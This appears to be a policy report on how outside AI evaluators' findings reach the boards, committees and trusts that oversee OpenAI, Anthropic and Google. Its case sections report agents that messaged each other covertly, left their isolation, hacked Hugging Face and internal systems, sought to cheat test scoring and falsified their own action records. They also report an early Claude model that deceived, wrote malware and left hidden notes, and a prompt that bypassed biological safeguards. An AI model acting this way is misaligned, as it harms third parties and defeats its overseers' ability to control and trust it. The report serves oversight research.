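OpenAI's board now has a committee that can halt a release, and the company's written process for safety concerns names that committee as a possible recipient. An unpaid red-teamer in Labenz's position would have a fair claim to be "providing services" and could use the Integrity Line without knowing anyone who knew a director. Removing him for using it would break OpenAI's rule against retaliation.

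However, OpenAI said it removed Labenz because he had talked to people outside the company, and the new policy would not have protected those conversations. It protects reports to government bodies but treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct. A tester who informally consulted friends in the field today, as Labenz did, could lose access just as quickly, and OpenAI could cite a written rule.

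In July 2023 the leading AI developers promised the White House that they would allow independent testing before release. Labenz hoped that year that this commitment would prevent OpenAI from again cutting off a tester for what he called a "controlled escalation". But a promise to allow testing does not give testers anyone to complain to.

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are at least public figures now. A tester could write to its chair, Zico Kolter, or to Paul Christiano without an introduction, and both could understand a technical report. In its published policies, OpenAI neither suggests this nor promises to protect a tester who does it.

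### A failed safeguard five days before launch

Suppose a non-profit is under contract to test a new model's safeguards against biological misuse. On a Thursday, with the launch planned for the following Tuesday, it finds a short prompt that gets past them in most attempts. It sends its contact at the company a full log the same day and says the launch should wait. At each numbered point below, someone who works for the company decides whether the finding goes further.

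At OpenAI:

1. The testing team decides whether to treat the result as a bug to patch over the weekend, dispute it, or put it before the SAG.
2. The SAG decides whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release without speaking to the evaluator.
3. Management decides whether to accept the recommendation.
4. Company leaders decide how much of this to include when they brief the SSC, which can stop the launch.

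If the evaluator hears nothing by Friday, it can report a safety concern to the compliance team. The team then chooses whether to tell the SSC, which adds a fifth decision. The team has no deadline, and only two working days remain before the launch. The quickest route is probably an email to Kolter, though it is uncertain whether the evaluator's contract allows that.

At Anthropic:

1. The team that commissioned the test decides whether to tell the RSO.
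2. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether to launch.
3. If the launch falls between Risk Reports, they decide whether to mention the finding to the board and the trust beforehand. If a report is due, they decide whether it describes the finding fairly.

An Anthropic employee who agreed with the evaluator could do more. The RSP commits the company to keep its filters against biological misuse at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. If the new prompt shows that the filters have weakened, the employee can report a possible breach of the policy. The people who receive the report decide whether it is substantiated and material. Anthropic must tell the board promptly only if it is both. Otherwise the directors hear about it in a quarterly update.

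The employee could also report that the RSO knew of the failed test and ignored it. The recipients would then have to include a director, whether or not a manager chose to pass the report on. The evaluator would need an employee willing to make the report and a real complaint about the RSO's conduct, since a difference of opinion might not count.

At Google:

1. Google DeepMind's staff compare the result with their own tests and decide which to believe.
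2. If they consider the model to be at a critical level, they decide whether the failure undermines the safety case. If they don't, the framework does not require a safety case, and the finding may go no further.
3. The Launch Review forum, or whichever body accepts the remaining risk, decides whether to go ahead.

Google's framework does not make clear whether an outside evaluator may use its escalation procedures. If the evaluator tried Google's whistleblowing channels, the company would have seven days to acknowledge the report, and by then the model would have been on sale for two days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave any deadlines in the survey.

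The evaluator could also report the finding to the California attorney general's hotline, which OpenAI's policy mentions. The hotline takes reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues" as well as breaches of the state's AI law. The attorney general's staff would have to understand the finding over a weekend and get a court order by Tuesday, unless a phone call from them was enough to make OpenAI wait.

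## Do the embedded evaluators of late 2026 have a route to the board?

At least one does. Transluce will work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take some disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will also receive its unredacted findings. Public accounts of the other embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic cover access and publication in some detail but don't establish whether those evaluators can reach a board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

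### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, as thezvi recounts.

Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Neither phrase specifies who inside the company must read a finding. CNBC (2026) listed the evaluators' reporting structure among the questions that the companies' pledges left open.

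Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

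With earlier access, an embedded evaluator could find a fault months before a launch, when a delay would harm the company less than it would three days beforehand. But directors may have no release decision to review at that stage, so the finding could stay with a research team for a long time unless the evaluator has a right to send it higher.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas for testing and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a director who relied on published reports would not know about the problem during the delay.

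The talks that followed were partly about secrecy. On 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One idea was to have staff watch embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That bar would be awkward for METR, which has agreements with both companies and, according to CNBC, fewer than 50 full-time staff.

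Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its discussions, and that the evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it normally redacted confidential information.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

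In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic said in its announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see "or how they should report what they find". Faculty could therefore report to the team it works with, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to the trust.

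Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more detailed. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

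Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. METR had weaker terms for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

These reports don't make clear whether METR can take a finding to the board, the trust or the RSO. Its right to publish gives it some leverage, since directors and trustees can read a published report. But it is unclear whether METR's staff can use the channel Anthropic's staff have for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy. If they can't, they have employee laptops but lack the channel that ensures a director hears an employee's complaint about the RSO.

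Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Those regulators have legal power over the banks. METR has no such power, so its influence depends on who reads its findings.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but, like METR, will be able to publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The outside reviewers whom the trust approves under the Responsible Scaling Policy don't need that permission, so SecureBio's review is probably a separate arrangement, and the trust may have had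 no say in it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the agreements' terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Developer | Length | Access to staff | Known recipients of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Unclear | Promised in general terms | Unclear |
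| METR | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | The public, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Approved staff, and Apollo can suggest others | The public, with redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's researchers, and the public in part |
| METR | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The public, with redactions |
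| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved researchers | The SSC in full, and the public with redactions |

Apollo Research is sending a team of six. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three questions.

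OpenAI will give Apollo code, training data, records of training runs and access to intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold or redact it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how missing evidence affects its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". A director who read the public report could therefore learn that evidence was missing, but not what it was.

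METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can examine versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR will set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on agreement about its scope.

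Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Its researchers will use its software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug unwanted behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such findings could improve a model without any director hearing about them.

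### What Transluce can take to the committee

Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests, records of earlier runs and documents supporting OpenAI's safety claims. Transluce can ask for more access and will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

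Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions follow a set order:

1. Transluce raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI.
2. The matter can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the SSC.
3. If that is insufficient, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

The last step is a direct route, because no manager decides whether the committee hears the complaint. It also makes clear that the tester may write to a director about such disputes.

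However, the procedure is written for disputes over working conditions. If Transluce's staff found during the assessment that an unreleased model was deceiving the people supervising it, they could argue that they were entitled to raise this, and a committee member would probably want to know. But Transluce does not describe a separate procedure for urgent warnings about a model, and OpenAI could object that the clause covers only the terms of the assessment.

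The SSC receives a "complete, unredacted version" of the findings. The public version will contain less, because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The complete version presumably includes those results. If so, the SSC may be the only recipient outside OpenAI's management of a warning about such a model.

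Transluce has not specified whether it or OpenAI will deliver the report, or whether the committee must reply. The work should end around mid-January 2027, six weeks after it starts in early December, and OpenAI may make several decisions about models before then. The committee may find the report most useful for judging how far to trust later briefings from management, because Transluce is checking the tests those briefings rely on.

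OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how evaluation results influence release decisions, according to thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's announcement. Transluce could then see whether unwelcome results reach the people who make those decisions.

It is unclear whether Apollo, METR and Goodfire have the same right as Transluce to approach the committee. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover oversight and dispute resolution, so the same procedure may well apply to all four.

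### The October dismissals

While OpenAI was negotiating these contracts in October, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. CNBC reported that, according to a spokesperson, they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

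All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

The two explanations could both be true, because an employee could break a rule by giving an evaluator information the evaluator needed. An outsider can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared.

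They could still affect what evaluators learn. An evaluator who has never worked at a company relies on staff to point out which records matter and which official explanations are incomplete. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues "are afraid to speak" and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had just lost his job, so he is not a neutral witness, but other employees could become more cautious without agreeing with him. The contact person is also the first step in Transluce's procedure for disputes, and anyone who takes on such a role after October has a reason to share less with an evaluator.

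Apollo's terms make informal warnings even harder. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who thought managers were hiding a problem would have to let the company know first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

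Employees can still report a safety concern to OpenAI's compliance team, which may pass it to the SSC. But the evaluator does not learn of the concern this way, even though an evaluator with access to the evidence might be best placed to show that the employee was right.

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised more. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

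thezvi welcomes the four assessments but argues that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On that question the SSC will still depend mainly on what the company tells it. thezvi also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem on Slack before anyone writes a formal report, so an evaluator who could read the messages might discover that an engineer had already raised the same concern, or that a manager had decided not to pass it on.

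Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the evaluators' staff and chooses whom they can interview. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo describe the same restrictions. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable precaution for people who will see secret models, but it also gives OpenAI a say over who examines it.

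OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. The company said assessors could ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier under the same conditions.

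On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a firm conclusion. The article is brief and from a minor outlet, and it may describe limits that Apollo had already accepted in November rather than a new restriction. An inconclusive evaluation by Apollo would be of limited use to a committee deciding whether to halt a model.

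### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

A different objection to Anthropic's choice of Accenture is that the two companies are business partners. They have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The concern is that a firm might soften a finding to protect a much larger contract.

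Anthropic said it was funding the work because of its "importance and urgency", and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. That answers the criticism about who pays for the evaluation, but not the one about the joint business group. An evaluator with other income is in a stronger position. METR, which relies on donations, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

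Accenture might not qualify as an outside reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports, depending on how Anthropic applies its ban on reviewers with a financial interest in the company. There is no public evidence that this ban, or the trust's right to approve reviewers, extends to embedded evaluators, so the trustees may have had no formal chance to object to Accenture's appointment.

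## Has any of these bodies acted on an outside evaluator's finding?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made changes after outsiders found problems. But none of the public accounts of the best-known cases establishes that a committee, council or trust held back a model because of an outside evaluator's finding.

A single case can seem to prove more than it does, because it may support any of three claims. The first is that the developer changed something after an outside finding, which is fairly easy to establish because companies like to announce repairs. The second is that an oversight body acted, which usually takes testimony or internal records to confirm. The third, and hardest to confirm, is that the body acted because of the outside finding, which requires knowing what its members had read and what persuaded them. If a launch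 is delayed in the week that an evaluator reports a problem, the reason could be an internal test from the same week.

### Zico Kolter's testimony

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified on 12 May 2026 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more information before its final review had ended up delaying the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

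This is good evidence that the committee acted, since Kolter was under oath and describing his own committee's work. But in the quoted testimony he doesn't say which models were delayed, when or why, and the campaign says it lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers.

The committee could only advise the full board until September 2024, so both formal requests probably came between then and the day Kolter testified. That puts them before the Hugging Face attack. One or both may also have come before the agreements of October 2025, which let the committee require OpenAI to halt a release. Kolter said "requested", so his testimony doesn't establish that the committee has ever used its power to require a halt.

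As of May 2026, OpenAI's committee had apparently never had to insist on a delay. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's judgement, or that the committee has asked only for delays management could easily accept, such as an extra week for a model that was already late.

The less formal delays may be more relevant to outside evaluators. A director who asks for more data presumably thinks some of the evidence in the briefing is insufficient. That evidence might have come from an outside test, if the director noticed that the evaluator had been given too little time, or equally from an internal test that staff had not finished. Kolter could probably say which it was without naming a model or revealing a secret.

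### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the case in which outside evaluators, OpenAI and the SSC all had a publicly acknowledged role. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other.

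About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows the chronology in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

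| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other messages during training | No response recorded at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during hacking tests | Responders traced the alert to the tests, and on-call staff advised that stopping them was not required |
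| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it crashed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Began a new round of hacking tests | OpenAI had resumed the tests after making security fixes |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

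Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident.

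OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet a team had seen agents using it in late May, and the people who responded to the alert on 27 June had traced it to agents using a message board. The most likely explanation is that the people who knew did not tell those who could have stopped the tests, or did not make clear why it mattered. An outside evaluator who had seen the same thing would have depended on some of the same employees to pass it on.

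The SSC may have known even less than the leaders of the response. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee took any part in the decisions that preceded the attack. The campaign quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The model behind most of this attack was never due for release, so an ordinary pre-release briefing might not have covered it.

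There is no public sign that an outside evaluator warned OpenAI before the attack. The case therefore shows only what happened when outsiders came in afterwards, not how the committee treats a timely warning.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings. METR says it agreed its terms with OpenAI on 29 July. It's unclear whether the SSC had any say in choosing the investigators or their questions.

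Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. They concluded that the final set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

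They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR had called for broader access, with outside experts investigating serious incidents able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results.

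The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and described their behaviour too charitably. They didn't catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

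Their findings would have interested any safety committee:

- Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few held back on ethical grounds, but such doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.
- Many agents wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified 97 as having this motive.
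- Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.
- Some of the exercises were impossible, which pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider whether the test itself had contributed.

The last finding is convenient for OpenAI because it puts some of the blame on a flawed test, but the company's own figures support it. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

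### What the investigators could not judge

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They ruled out all others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

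The outsiders therefore never assessed the human decisions. They weren't asked whether the on-call staff should have stopped the tests on 27 June, or whether OpenAI should have resumed them on 7 July. The SSC most needed an independent view on these questions, since OpenAI's researchers had the same transcripts as the outsiders and could judge the agents' behaviour themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. Its private report to OpenAI included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

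METR was unusually open that its wish for other developers to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response. A director who read only the public version would not know what the draft had said, and it is unclear whether the SSC received the private version. Transluce's agreement of November 2026 does give the committee Transluce's full findings.

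### What the committee did after the attack

In its first notice about the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and was regularly briefing the committee on strict new controls and their impact. A week later it said it would discuss the matter with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete.

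The technical report is vaguer. OpenAI wrote that the repairs and the investigation had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and then described what the SAG and the SSC do in general. This could mean that the committee questioned the plan closely and changed it, or that it heard a presentation and raised no objection. Neither statement identifies anything the committee asked for, refused or decided.

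OpenAI itself changed a great deal. The company:

- locked away the research model that had driven the attack
- cut back the internet access available to models under test
- required automated monitoring of the chains of thought of its more capable models during tool-using training and tests
- paused some use of its most capable models in research, and reviewed workloads one by one before allowing them to resume, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)
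- told responders to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The monitoring may be the most important change. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

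OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It attributed its stronger safeguards to the attack and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Axios reported that the company had first described pausing some work in connection with Astra's hacking ability, so even the clearest delay after the attack had at least two causes.

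Outside evaluators' influence on OpenAI's measures is hard to isolate. OpenAI announced strict controls on 21 July, eight days before METR's agreement, so METR's findings can't have prompted them. Some later measures match the investigators' findings. For example, METR described agents following orders from other agents, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI said the outside work "informed" its own analysis, but its staff were studying the same events, and it has not identified any measure it adopted because of METR or Redwood.

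OpenAI is also writing new rules on escalating this kind of misbehaviour, including who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. As the technical report describes them, the rules cover warnings from automated monitors and employees. The passage does not mention warnings from outside evaluators or any point at which staff must tell the SSC.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would covertly work against its developers. Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally", and Anthropic published that advice in the Claude Opus 4 system card that May.

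Apollo had found that the early version deceived people strategically more often than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and many of its tests put the model in extreme situations.

Anthropic didn't release that version. It wrote in the system card that the early model had been too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that further training had largely fixed this. The final model came out on 22 May 2025. Anthropic also said that Apollo's results largely matched its own observations of the early version, so it might have made the same fix if Apollo had never tested the model.

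It's also unclear whether Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust discussed Apollo's advice. Under the 2025 policy, they should have received it before the release, along with management's explanation that the problem was fixed. Letting the release go ahead would have been reasonable on that evidence, so a release on schedule doesn't show whether they considered the warning carefully or never saw it.

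Even so, Anthropic published, in Apollo's words, a recommendation against its own model, which let outsiders ask the company about it. If Apollo had sent the same sentence privately, only Anthropic and Apollo would know about this case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly undermine the company's work or its safeguards. METR commented on drafts of the pilot report, and Anthropic adopted some of its suggestions before publishing the report in October 2025. In its published review, METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. In 2026 METR reached a similar verdict on the report for Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that some of the evidence might be weaker than it looked if the model could tell when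 it was being tested.

These reviews are useful because a reader can compare the company's argument with a critic's. They improved the documents and perhaps the research behind them. But METR accepted the main conclusion both times, so neither review forced the board or the trust to choose between METR and management.

It is unclear whether the trust has used the right it gained in April 2026 to request such a review, since one could take place without outsiders knowing.

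Anthropic had its own security incidents that summer. Axios reported that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted the discovery, which Anthropic made itself. Anthropic was responsible to look, but this doesn't show how the company or the trust would treat an outside evaluator's warning. The public summaries of the breaches don't establish what part, if any, the trust played in the response.

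### Safeguard failures found by government institutes

The best evidence of findings leading quickly to repairs comes from government testers. After the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said these led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforced its policies, and further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

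Anthropic described a larger change in September 2025. The two institutes had found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that they got past Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, instead of blocking the one example.

In these cases, a tester reported a particular weakness and engineers then fixed that weakness, so the finding fairly clearly led to the repair. However, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publicise these examples, so they may be better than the typical case. The public evidence for Google is thinner, because the UK institute's early access to Gemini 3 doesn't show that a finding led to a repair.

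Developers rarely need a director's permission to make repairs like these, so the repairs show that outside evaluators can influence a developer, but not whether they can influence the boards, trusts and committees that oversee it. A finding that calls for a delay instead of a repair would be a better test of those bodies, and the Apollo case is the closest public example.

### The cases compared

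Most entries in the last two columns of the table are unknown. The table includes the Labenz case because it has the clearest causal link between a warning and an action, even though it involved a single director of OpenAI's earlier board. By Labenz's account, she questioned staff because he had warned her.

| Case | Did the developer change something after an outside finding? | Did an oversight body act? | Did it act because of the outside finding? |
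|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Labenz and GPT-4, 2022 | Partly, and about a year later | One director questioned staff | Yes, by his account, but no delay followed |
| Delays requested by OpenAI's SSC, by May 2026 | Not known | Yes, according to Kolter's testimony | Not known |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Many changes, some made before the outside investigation | The SSC received briefings and oversaw the review | Not known |
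| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Yes, OpenAI reported patches | Not known | Not known |
| Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes, though Anthropic had seen the problem too | Not known | Not known |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025–2026 | Yes, Anthropic revised the pilot report | Not known | Not known |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes, within one business day | Not known | Not known |
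| UK institute and OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes, several repairs | Not known | Not known |
| UK and US institutes and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Yes, Anthropic restructured them | Not known | Not known |

"Not known" is weak evidence that nothing happened. Before Kolter testified, a table like this one would have listed no confirmed delay by the SSC, although the committee had formally requested two. The public learned of them through a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure, not from OpenAI or an evaluator.

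Even if an outside warning did persuade a committee to hold back a model, confidentiality could keep that from becoming public. An evaluator may know that it sent a warning but not who read it, and its contract may forbid it to publish the warning before launch. A director may know why the committee asked for a delay but has a duty to protect the company's confidential information. Employees who know about both the warning and the reason for the delay can lose their jobs for sharing sensitive material.

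There are also reasons to think that such a case may not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic publicise repairs that outside testers prompted, and announcing a delay made on an evaluator's advice would help show that their oversight works. The evaluator would also want to mention it when seeking funds or better access. But customers and regulators would learn that the company had been about to release an unsafe model, so the company might prefer to describe the delay as extra testing.

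## What would make such a body a dependable recipient of outside warnings?

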